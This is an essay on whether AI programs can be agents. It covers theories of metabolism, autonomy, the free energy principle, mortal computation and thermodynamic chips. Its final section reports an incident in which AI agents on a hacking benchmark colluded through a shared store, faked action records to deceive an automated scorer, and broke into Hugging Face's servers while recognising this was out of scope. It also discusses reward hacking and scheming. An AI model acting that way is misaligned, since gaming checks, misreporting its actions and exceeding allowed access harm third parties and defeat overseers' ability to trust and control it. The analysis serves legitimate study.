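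### Three senses of metabolism

Metabolism is the way an organism obtains and uses energy and matter. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, distinguished three senses of the word and asked which kinds of artificial life each sense would allow. The argument about agency relies on the same distinctions, though Boden was writing about life.

In the weakest sense, to metabolize is to depend on energy to exist. Virtual creatures do this. Boden's example is Tierra, a computer world in which strings of code copy themselves, compete for memory and evolve. If someone unplugs the computer, Tierra disappears. A running language model and a screen saver also metabolize in this sense.

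In the second sense, each individual must have its own supply of energy, which it spends on its behaviour. Around 1950, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two small robots, the "tortoises" Elmer and Elsie, that moved around the floor on battery power and stopped now and then to recharge. Boden accepts that such robots would count as alive in this sense. Tierra's creatures would not. Many programs simulate animals whose energy rises when they eat and falls when they fight or mate, but that energy is a number in memory, and the computer runs on electricity from the wall.

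In the third sense of metabolism, an organism also uses energy to build and maintain its own body, which the tortoises never did. It makes its own molecules, stores surplus energy and gets rid of its waste. Biologists normally use the word in this sense, and Boden thinks life requires this kind of metabolism. That requirement excludes virtual creatures and existing robots, although she allows that a future robot with a suitable chemistry of its own might qualify.

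Boden holds that even a very detailed simulation of metabolism is not metabolism. The computer game *Creatures* gave its animals 255 virtual chemicals, with reactions that modelled glucose use, the effects of poisons and antibody production. Its main designer regarded the animals as primitive forms of life. Boden objected that the game contained no actual glucose and therefore no actual metabolism.

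### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

Someone could accept all this and still say that an agent needn't be alive. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues don't mention being alive. But those conditions do give self-maintenance a central place.

The first condition, individuality, requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. A cell does this by continually producing its molecules and the membrane around them. A robot is a single object because its parts are bolted together and because its designer finds it useful to treat them as one thing, and neither reason satisfies the condition.

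The second condition, interactional asymmetry, says that the system must be a source of changes in how it interacts with its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues write an ordinary physical interaction as two equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E) and dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. The equations treat both sides alike. An agent also changes one of those conditions, p, over some period T, in a way that depends on its own state:

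Δp = H_T(S)

A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in almost the same way for most of the descent, but the diver's muscles caused the change from standing on rock to falling freely. The two heater programs also seem to satisfy this equation, since each switches a heater according to its own state, so the other conditions have to exclude them.

Normativity, the third condition, requires that these changes serve a norm of the system's own. Unlike a physical law such as gravity, a norm can be violated, as when a cell fails to find food. Barandiaran and colleagues trace the cell's norm to its precariousness. The cell decays unless it keeps acting, so some conditions are good for it and others bad, whatever an observer thinks.

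| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction serve its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell that water enters by osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium that swims toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

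Under these criteria, whether something is the agent depends on the interaction. A kitten isn't the agent when its mother pulls it closer, but it could be when it crawls to her.

### ChatGPT under the three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, applied these conditions to ChatGPT and found that it fails the first and third and only partly meets the second.

The program lacks individuality because people and their tools produce and maintain it. It is even hard to say whether the individual would be the text being processed, the trained network or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes. The main memory of most computers loses its contents unless a circuit refreshes them many times a second, so a running program is literally precarious. But the refresh circuit isn't part of the program, and it would refresh meaningless bits in the same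 way.

ChatGPT lacks norms of its own, they argue, because engineers chose the measure of error it was trained to reduce, and because acting badly doesn't put it at risk of decay. They add that language models don't detect their mistakes unless someone asks. Models trained to reason at length now often detect an error midway, which weakens this part of the argument, but a wrong answer still doesn't put the model at risk of decay.

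The second condition is less clear-cut. A language model by itself runs only when prompted, and *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) describes such models as dormant between calls. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that memory, planning and tools make the model more of a source of what happens, because its earlier output then guides its later steps.

They also allow norms that don't come from metabolism. A person's habits can sustain one another, and a philosopher may struggle to get a sentence right because she sees herself as a philosopher, even though her cells don't depend on it. This looks like the easiest way for a program to have norms of its own, since its pattern of behaviour must maintain itself but others can maintain the hardware. A language-model agent might keep notes about its projects, act on them and rewrite them as it goes. If the projects survive only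 because the agent keeps working on them, it has a simple version of such a self-sustaining pattern. Barandiaran and Almendros don't think existing language models have achieved this kind of individuality, but their theory doesn't obviously rule it out.

### Goals that come from outside

Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that an organism's first goal is to keep manufacturing itself, and that nobody had to give it this goal. An algorithm gets its instructions, data and objective from people, so it always acts on someone else's behalf. He would rename the field of AI "algorithmic mimicry", because he thinks its programs can only imitate agency.

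This combines a claim about where goals come from with a claim about who does the upkeep. It depends mostly on the claim about upkeep, because the origin of a goal can't settle the question alone. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who developed the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, allowed that people could design a living system. Jaeger himself predicts that if artificial general intelligence arrives, it will come from a biological laboratory. A cell made there would have a designer, but it would still have to feed and repair itself.

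Jaeger also points out that engineers keep software and hardware as separate as they can, whereas an organism has no such division. That separation lets a technician replace a graphics card without changing the program, so people can do the upkeep that the program doesn't do for itself.

### Patients and parasites

Organisms also depend on outside help. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, makes this point against the demand that a replicator sustain itself. A virus relies on its host's entire metabolism, and people can't make all the amino acids they need.

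A hospital patient may rely on nurses, a drip and a ventilator that runs on mains electricity. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that someone in a nurse's care is literally a patient, not an agent. They seem right about the nurse's care, but while the ventilator keeps her alive, the same patient might telephone her lawyer and change her will, which is certainly an action.

A patient on a ventilator can still meet the three conditions. The ventilator takes over only her breathing, while her body still repairs its tissues and her brain cells still pump ions across their membranes. Similarly, a tapeworm lives on food that another animal has digested, but it builds its own body from that food. A program on a graphics card, by contrast, doesn't build or repair any of the hardware it runs on.

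A virus is closer to the program, because it does nothing to maintain itself outside a cell and relies mostly on the cell when inside one. But someone who accepts the three conditions can deny that a virus is an agent. Parasites show that an agent can depend heavily on others, but they don't show that something can be an agent without maintaining any part of itself.

Gradual replacement is a harder case for the argument. Boden notes that a pacemaker isn't alive, though its user may depend on it. Suppose machines take over more and more of a patient's bodily upkeep, eventually including that of her brain cells, while she goes on making decisions as before. Calling her an agent throughout means giving up the requirement of physical self-maintenance. The alternatives are to say at which step she stopped being one, or to accept that agency comes in degrees. The example assumes that her ability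 to make decisions would survive the replacement, but nobody knows whether it would.

### The model, the data centre and the firm

A defender of artificial agents could also draw the boundary around a larger system that does maintain itself. For example, a firm might run a language model on 1,000 graphics cards that, with their cooling, draw a megawatt. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $2,400 a day. The firm pays for power, staff and replacement cards by selling the model's answers, so if customers stop paying, the cards eventually shut down.

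Boden notes that autopoiesis in the abstract can apply to business organizations and whole societies, although these aren't living organisms. Tomczyk compares theories that base agency on intentions with theories that base it on autonomy. She argues that only theories based on autonomy can show agency in a system that contains humans but isn't itself human.

The wider boundary changes the result of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test. Text about Oslo had almost no value for a graphics card, but the same knowledge can have a lot of value for the firm. If someone scrambled it, the answers would get worse, customers would leave and the firm might close.

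However, the self-maintaining system here is the firm. It could switch to a cheaper model and carry on, just as it replaces its cards. Being replaceable doesn't prove that the model isn't an agent, since the firm could also replace its director, who certainly is one. But unlike the model, the director would meet the three conditions without the firm, because her body maintains itself wherever she works. The model is more like a liver, which does complicated work that an animal needs without being a second agent inside it.

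The firm and the model can also have different goals. A chess program that plays to lose might earn plenty of money from beginners who enjoy winning. The firm's survival would then be evidence only of the firm's goal of making money, not of the program's goal of losing. A firm with other profitable products could even keep a model that earned nothing.

It is also hard to decide where to draw the system's boundary. Barandiaran and Almendros emphasize that language models depend on underpaid workers who prepare and check data, on large amounts of energy and on long supply chains. A system that included the power station and the chip factory would also include thousands of people. It would therefore contain many agents, but we would learn little about the model from that.

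### Energy as a stored number

An alternative to widening the boundary is to make the program obtain a resource through its own actions. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) ran experiments in which language-model agents had to gather simulated energy. Such experiments can show how a model behaves when the rules make a resource necessary, and whether it puts that resource ahead of other aims.

The energy in a simulation like this is a stored number, which the programmer can change at will. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 flips five bits in ordinary binary notation, and the graphics card draws the same power afterwards. By contrast, a battery holding 100 joules can't deliver 1,000, even if someone changes its display to read 1,000.

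The stored number and the electricity can even move in opposite directions. Suppose each step in a simulated world lowers an agent's stored energy by one unit. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each step uses far more electricity than one that moves immediately, but both lose one unit. If an agent starves, the computer stops calculating its moves and uses less electricity.

These agents' energy packets are therefore simulated, the kind Boden contrasted with the tortoises' batteries. The experiments can still provide evidence about goals, because an agent that reliably gathers simulated energy is pursuing something at the computational level, even though it does nothing to keep its chip running.

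### Language models that reproduce

Hintze gave language models a budget that is more closely connected to physical work. The models reproduce by training their offspring. Each one carries a "genome", a string of text that is both the program that builds and trains a new model and the text that the new model learns to write. A surrounding program, "the box", runs the genome, prompts the trained model to write it out again and uses the result for the next generation. The model's copying errors are the mutations.

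The simplest genome was 1,791 bytes long and produced a model with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and all the others had fatal errors. To study selection, he then started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier, only about 5.5% of whose offspring were exact. In each generation, every model received a budget B of 40 trillion floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Its own training used C of them, and each offspring cost a fixed R, or one trillion. The number of offspring was therefore

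k = (B − C) / R, rounded down, and never below zero

The ancestor needed 15.6 trillion operations to train, which left enough operations for 24 offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. The improvement came from two mutations, one that widened the network and one that raised its learning rate.

The training operations counted in this experiment were arithmetic that a chip really did. An H100 at its rated best uses 0.7 picojoules per operation, so 40 trillion operations would take 28 joules, though small models would probably need much more because they use such a chip inefficiently. But the models would have exactly as many offspring on a chip that used ten times the energy per operation. Hintze counted operations partly because, unlike time, they don't depend on the hardware. The models also didn't have to earn anything, because the box gave each of them the same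 budget.

The box's rules strongly affected whether the population survived. In an earlier run, the box chose parents by how little training they did. A mutant that barely trained was chosen in 99 of the 100 draws in one generation. Its offspring couldn't copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation.

Hintze also followed single lineages that carried extra content. One carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, that did not affect selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. Another carried a controller for catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and selection depended on the controller's score. Its score rose from roughly chance to perfect in 107 steps. Block-catching became a goal of the lineage because Hintze chose to reward it, as an engineer chooses a measure of error.

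These models come closer to individuality than ChatGPT does, since each is the product of an earlier model's activity. But after its training a model doesn't repair or renew itself, and the box runs, trains and samples it. Hintze compares the box to a virus's host cell. He concludes that the models can meet a Darwinian definition of life, which requires reproduction, inherited variation and selection but doesn't require an individual to maintain itself.

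### Paying for real computing time

Suppose a program rents the card it runs on and has to earn the rent, as the two-site process did. Its programmer can no longer refill the budget by typing in a larger number, because the card's owner must be paid in real money. If the program runs out of money, the physical card stops running it. In this respect the program is like Grey Walter's tortoises, whose supply of electricity depended on what they did.

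But only about 2% to 3% of the rent pays for the card's electricity. The rest covers the chip, the building, the staff and the owner's profit. Hintze estimates that two days on a rented Nvidia H200 cost $100 to $200, or about $2 to $4 an hour. A 700-watt card uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours in an hour, which costs 7 cents at the firm's rate. If higher demand doubled the rent, the program would have to earn twice as much to use the same amount of energy.

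Boden describes ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell, as an energy currency. A cell gets energy from ATP by breaking it down, whereas money provides energy only if somebody accepts it as payment. People also buy food with money, but they digest the food themselves.

The program may also have less to lose than a cell. If the owner of its hardware stops it, its files can stay on a disk and run again later. Boden would similarly call a frozen spore whose metabolism has stopped completely suspended, not dead, as long as it could start again. But Maturana and Varela held that a living system dies when it stops producing itself. Even on their view, a program with exact copies on ten machines loses little when one of them shuts down. A program would face a risk more like a cell's in "mortal computation", where it can't outlive its hardware.

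A program that pays for its own hosting still relies on the hosting firm for repairs. A more capable program could take over much of the firm's management by monitoring its own cards, ordering replacements before the old ones failed and hiring technicians to install them. Boden's third sense of metabolism would still exclude it, because it wouldn't build its body through its own chemistry. The conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues might not exclude it, since they don't require any particular chemistry. The individual would have to be the program together with its cards and bank account, with the program regulating the rest. Evidence for this would come from purchase orders and repair records, because the cards would give off much the same heat whoever ordered them.

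## Hardware whose own noise does the computing

Someone who thinks a program must maintain itself to be an agent can also refuse to restate the physical criteria in terms of program states. On this view the criteria are about matter, and an ordinary computer that fails them isn't an agent. Engineers are now building chips that make this view easier to test. These chips use thermal noise to do some of the computing, so heat and inference are much more closely connected in them than in a graphics card.

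### A plasma and a paused simulation

In *Life as Plasmas*, Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) ask which kinds of matter could be alive or have a mind. Their main example is a dusty plasma, an ionized gas containing small grains of dust. While ions flow past them, the grains can attract one another and form strings and helices, which fall apart at once if the flow is switched off. But a simulation of the same plasma can be paused for a year and then resumed, which Hinrichs and colleagues take to show that the simulation has nothing at stake.

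They set five conditions: a system must take in free energy, produce entropy, determine its own future more than its surroundings do, use energy to keep information it would otherwise lose, and respond to noise without falling apart. They think digital programs fail because they run on "equilibrium hardware". But a working graphics card is far from equilibrium. Its main memory, which needs constant refreshing, should also meet the condition about keeping information. A hard drive would not meet that condition, since it keeps its data without power.

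The remaining argument is that a program doesn't maintain its hardware. Hinrichs and colleagues assumed this rather than measuring it, by setting the physical closure of their digital example to zero. They tested their measures on two other systems, a convection pattern driven from outside and a chemical pattern that maintains itself. The score for keeping information was +0.69 for the convection pattern and −0.69 for the chemical one, the opposite of what they expected, so they don't claim to have measured a difference in closure. Their laboratory plasma also needs an external voltage and a supply of gas, so people keep it going much as they keep a program going.

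### The free energy principle

Many defenders of the physical view rely on the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed as a theory of the brain. Researchers have since applied it to immune systems, growing embryos and social networks, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

The principle starts from the fact that anything that lasts must keep returning to a fairly small set of states. A living person's temperature, for example, stays near 37 °C. A state is surprising, in the technical sense, if it is improbable for that kind of system, and its surprise is −log p. Wiese (2024), in *Artificial consciousness*, explains how the principle divides the world into a system's internal states, the external states around it and the sensory and active states in between. The internal states encode a guess, q, about the external ones. Under certain conditions,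 one can describe the system as reducing its variational free energy:

F = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(o, x)] = −log p(o) + KL(q(x) ‖ p(x|o))

Here o is what the system senses, x is the external state, and p is the system's model of how the two are related. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is never negative, so F can't be lower than the surprise, −log p(o).

Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or warm. A sensor reads "cold" 90% of the time in a cold room and 20% of the time in a warm one. If it reads "cold", the surprise is 0.60 nats, and the probability that the room is cold is 82%. A system that still puts that probability at 50% has a free energy of 0.86 nats. As its estimate moves to 82%, its free energy falls to 0.60 nats, the lowest possible value for that reading. The system could also act, for instance by moving somewhere it expects a less surprising reading.

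The principle takes a system's usual states as given. If it applied to the two heater programs, the original would count as expecting 20 °C and the inverted one as expecting 5 °C or 30 °C, and each would be doing well by its own standard. The two programs would then have different goals, but an observer could identify those goals only after seeing what temperature the room ends up at.

### One free energy or two

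The 0.86 nats in this example aren't energy. In physics, the free energy of a body at a fixed temperature is U − TS, its energy minus its temperature times its entropy. Variational free energy got its name because it has the same form, with −log p(o, x) in place of energy. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) treats the two as different but formally related quantities. A quotation in *Derivation of the Variational Bayes Equations* (2019) gives the main reason for distinguishing them, which is that variational free energy concerns the hidden states that a system represents, while thermodynamic free energy concerns the physical states that represent them.

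Friston often ran the two together in his early writings, according to *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025). But the same paper also shows how they can coincide. A device in surroundings at temperature T eventually settles into a distribution p, in which a state of energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT). If its present distribution is q, it has extra free energy of

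F[q] − F[p] = kT × KL(q‖p)

and dissipates this as it settles. Suppose a device has one state for "cold" and another for "warm", and settles into "cold" 82% of the time. If it starts at 50%, it dissipates 0.26 kT, or 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. The variational free energy in the example also fell by 0.26 nats. The two agree because the device's own physical probabilities serve as its guess about the room.

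*Psychophysical identity and free energy* (Kiefer, 2020) considers whether the brain could work like this, with its thermodynamic free energy directly encoding its variational free energy. For this, populations of neurons would have to represent probabilities through their random activity. A graphics card, by contrast, can store the guess as two ordinary numbers. When it changes them from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.82 and 0.18, the variational free energy falls by the same 0.26 nats, but the energy used depends on the card.

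Whether there are one or two free energies therefore depends on how a device encodes its guesses. Friston's later *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) distinguishes them differently, assigning thermodynamic free energy to an ensemble of particles and variational free energy to a single particle. In *Mortal Computation* (2023), Ororbia and Friston still argue that the two have the same minima, which would make good inference thermodynamically efficient as well. They don't extend this to inference simulated on an ordinary computer, because moving data between memory and processor takes extra energy.

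### Fire and flaming letters

In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) uses this connection to argue against digital agents. He thinks an agent needs both constraint and entropy. Constraints, such as the wiring of a brain, store what the agent knows, while entropy, as random variation, makes it move and try new things. He compares this to building a fire, where someone arranges the kindling and logs but the fire then grows by itself.

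Kiefer argues that in a living thing, small-scale fluctuations combine into larger-scale activity. An animal's desires are fairly stable patterns in this noisy activity, so they can change, and people can alter some of their innate fears. A digital computer suppresses such fluctuations, so the random motion of its electrons has no effect on what the program does. Kiefer compares the program to a sign made of flaming letters. The fire is real, but the message depends only on the shape of the letters, and light bulbs could spell the same message. He concludes that there may be no coherent agent at the scale where we attribute intelligence to an AI system.

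He is right that digital hardware suppresses noise, but it isn't clear that this rules out agency. Wiese, who also works with the free energy principle, writes that in brains too, the random fluctuations of individual neurons can average out without affecting the behaviour of the population. If a brain can be an agent at a scale where much of this noise has gone, we would need to know how much noise agency requires before ruling out digital hardware.

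Kiefer's idea of life is broad enough to include fire, although he adds that complex life uses entropy to build structures it can pass on. He accepts that plankton are "deeply aligned" with human beings, in that both have motives grounded in entropy. He regards such motives as necessary for sharing human values, but specific goals also depend on factors such as culture and learning. Even if one could prove that a chip had the right kind of noise, that would not show what its goals were.

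### Computation that dies with its hardware

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" for programs that can't outlive their hardware. Ordinary software is immortal in the sense that a company can copy a model's weights to another chip of the same type and run them there. But even if someone could record all the connection strengths in Wiese's brain, he points out, they would be useless in another brain with different connections.

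An engineer could build chips like this on purpose. If the components of a cheap analogue chip varied by several percent and each chip learned to work around its own defects, the learned settings would be wrong for any other chip. Hinton thinks this approach would make hardware cheaper and allow a very large network to run on a few watts. Ororbia and Friston emphasize the energy a chip could save by computing inside its memory. They put the energy used to move data to and from separate memory at nearly 100 times that used for the arithmetic.

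Something can be mortal without maintaining itself. An analogue chip that sorts photographs of cats might lose everything it had learned when it broke, without having done anything to avoid breaking. Another chip could learn much of the same skill by copying its answers.

Wiese, writing about consciousness rather than agency, considers four ways in which conscious organisms differ from ordinary computers. The organisms' computations depend closely on their particular bodies, use little energy, follow the same causal paths as the physical processes they describe, and help keep the organism in existence. He doesn't think consciousness requires the first two. He defends the third as a plausible requirement but thinks the fourth may be too demanding.

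His argument about causal paths concerns computers with a von Neumann architecture, which keep memory separate from the processor. In an organism, some internal states act directly on sensory and active states. In a computer that simulates the organism, numbers in memory stand for all of these states, and one number can affect another only through the processor. One could in principle remove a brain from its body and connect it to another body, but one couldn't do the same with the part of an ordinary computer that simulates a brain. One could, however, copy the program into a robot.

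The condition doesn't depend on heat or noise. Wiese says that computers that don't separate memory from processing might meet it, so a perfectly deterministic chip that computes inside its memory could qualify. A noisy chip might not meet the condition if it exchanged all its data with an ordinary processor. It is also hard to say how direct the causal path has to be, since even signals between neurons pass through synapses.

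His reasoning applies less clearly to agency. Wiese notes that two programs playing chess inside a simulation are really playing chess, while simulated rain makes nobody outside the simulation wet. He thinks consciousness can't depend on an observer's point of view the way wetness seems to in this example. If agency is more like playing chess, a simulated agent could be a real one, just as a chess program that beats a person has really won, however the machine computed its moves.

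*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) finds that the dispute over AI consciousness is partly about which level of description matters. In its illustrative calculations, the probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how one weighs the levels and interprets the evidence. The dispute over agency is similar, since two people could agree about everything a chip does and still disagree about whether to judge its agency by its circuits or its program.

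### How a chip samples with its own noise

A thermodynamic chip comes closest to what Kiefer wants. Its simplest part might be a circuit with two low-energy states and a small barrier between them. Thermal noise keeps switching the circuit between these states. If the "warm" state has 1.5 kT more energy than the "cold" state, the circuit spends about 82% of its time in "cold". Reading it 1,000 times, with long enough pauses, would give "cold" about 820 times.

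This amounts to sampling from a probability distribution, which an engineer chooses by setting the energies. She can also connect many such circuits so that the energy depends on which neighbours agree. A hundred of them have about 10³⁰ joint states, far too many to list, but the chip can sample them without a list because the noise takes it to low-energy states more often than to high-energy ones.

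Noise can also solve problems in ordinary algebra. A spring of stiffness A, shaken by thermal noise, has an average squared displacement of kT/A. Measuring how much it moves therefore gives 1/A. For two connected springs with energy x² + xy + y², the stiffnesses form a matrix, and the way the springs move together gives its inverse:

| Stiffness matrix | Average products of displacements, in units of kT |
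|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2/3, −1/3 |
| 1, 2 | −1/3, 2/3 |

The same method works for larger matrices. The answer is approximate because it comes from averaging random samples. With 10,000 independent samples, each average squared displacement would typically be off by about 1.4%, and halving the error would take four times as many samples.

The company Normal Computing is developing such a chip, with electrical components that fluctuate like connected springs, according to Communications of the ACM's *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*. Another company, Extropic, has a prototype that works alongside ordinary processors. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, estimates practical gains of about 100 times for niche applications and up to 10,000 times in specific cases, but the article gives no measurements to support these figures. David Atienza, an engineer at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology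 in Lausanne, told the magazine that scaling the technology to large language models remains a challenge. Wolpert thinks the technology will probably take decades to reach its full potential.

A 10,000-fold energy saving would cut an H100's energy use per arithmetic operation from about 250 million times kT ln 2 to about 25,000 times, which is still far above the physical minimum.

In an ideal sampling circuit, though, heat and inference are directly connected in a way they are not in a graphics card. If the circuit starts at 50% and settles at 82%, it dissipates the 0.26 kT calculated earlier, and that number also measures how inaccurate the initial 50% estimate was.

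The connection doesn't make the circuit an agent. Once it has settled, it keeps producing samples, but it is in equilibrium and on average gives off no more heat. (A real chip would still use power to set the energies and read out the results.) Schrödinger identified equilibrium with death, and a circuit in equilibrium would fail the second condition of Hinrichs and colleagues, which requires it to produce entropy. While the circuit is settling, it loses free energy, but so does a cooling cup of coffee, which isn't trying to infer the temperature of the room.

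Measuring the circuit's heat also can't reveal what its samples are for. If the samples switched a heater on and off, crossing two wires would swap when the heater is on and when it is off, as in the two heater programs, but the circuit would still dissipate the same amount of heat for any given reading.

### The same sampler on a graphics card

A graphics card can simulate this circuit with pseudorandom numbers, which a formula produces from a starting number called a seed. The card can also give "cold" 82% of the time. With a good enough formula, nobody could tell from the samples alone which machine produced them.

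The noisy circuit and the graphics card still respond differently to heat. If the circuit warms from 300 to 330 kelvin while its energies stay the same, the share of "cold" falls from about 82% to 80%, because the probabilities depend on E/kT. The graphics card would keep giving 82% until it became too hot to work properly. But engineers would probably treat the circuit's change to 80% as an error and correct for it, and that correction wouldn't make the circuit any less of an agent.

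Randomness also enters a language model when it picks the next token from its probabilities. The random numbers usually come from software, but they could come from a noisy circuit instead. Kiefer calls this kind of change "a first step" toward mortal computation, and adds that in living things the variability pervades the whole system. The change would not alter any token's probability. Its main practical effect is that an engineer could no longer replay a conversation from its seed, unless she had recorded the random bits. By Rovelli's standard, under which an independent agent is one too complex to reconstruct, losing the seed might make the model look slightly more independent, though its goals would be the same.

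Even if someone built a machine with noise in every weight and every step, a graphics card could add pseudorandom noise in the same places, and the two machines would again behave alike. This is a problem for Kiefer, who expects digital agents to behave badly in ways that living ones usually don't. If a digital copy of a noisy agent behaves just like the original, the bad behaviour can't come from digital hardware alone. It must come from the kind of program people usually run on it. He could reply that nobody can simulate a living thing's noise in enough detail. That may be true, but this practical limit doesn't show that a perfect copy would lack motives.

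### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Kiefer mainly expects reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot that loses points for seeing a mess might switch off its camera. He argues that a system trained only to maximize a reward has no reason to avoid this, and that more capable systems should do it more. But he thinks such systems lack the kind of motives living things have, and he counts this as evidence that they won't become the successful Machiavellian schemers some people fear.

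An incident in July 2026 is relevant to both expectations. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and use one particular weakness to capture a "flag", a secret string of text. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

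An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files this way. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness.

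They therefore set out to deceive the scorer. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such fakes in about 7% of the records they examined, all in small tests. To learn how the scorer worked, the agents also looked for a way into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 11 July they got their own code running on its servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

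On one reading, this was reward hacking on a very large scale, much as Kiefer expected. The agents were trying to get a passing score. Whenever they explained why they wanted to alter the records, they said it was to fool the scorer, not people. Activity at Hugging Face fell once many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced little that would help with the scorer. A reader's comment on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* similarly suggests that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful.

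On the other reading, the attack is evidence against Kiefer's doubts about schemers. The agents planned for days, divided up the work, hid evidence and broke into a real company's servers, although they recognized that this was out of scope and unethical. The post's author, one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot. The company has much the same problem whether or not the agents have motives like those of living things.

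The agents also did things that are hard to explain as each one maximizing its own score. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. Other agents recruited them for this, often choosing ones with little budget left. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain this behavior, but the investigators weren't asked to look into that.

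The evidence doesn't settle which reading is better. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and didn't study how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable. The records show agents deceiving a scorer to get a better test result. Scheming, as AI safety researchers usually use the term, would involve hiding longer-term aims from people.

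The message board is also awkward for Kiefer's claim about scale. One of his signs of real agency is that the decisions of small agents combine into a larger one. Hundreds of agents that share plans, and sometimes sacrifice their own runs for the group, look a lot like that. Kiefer could answer that these agents were connected only to one another, and that the noise in the silicon played no part. But under his theory, 700 programs could then carry out a coordinated attack with no agent at the scale of the attack, or even of a single program.
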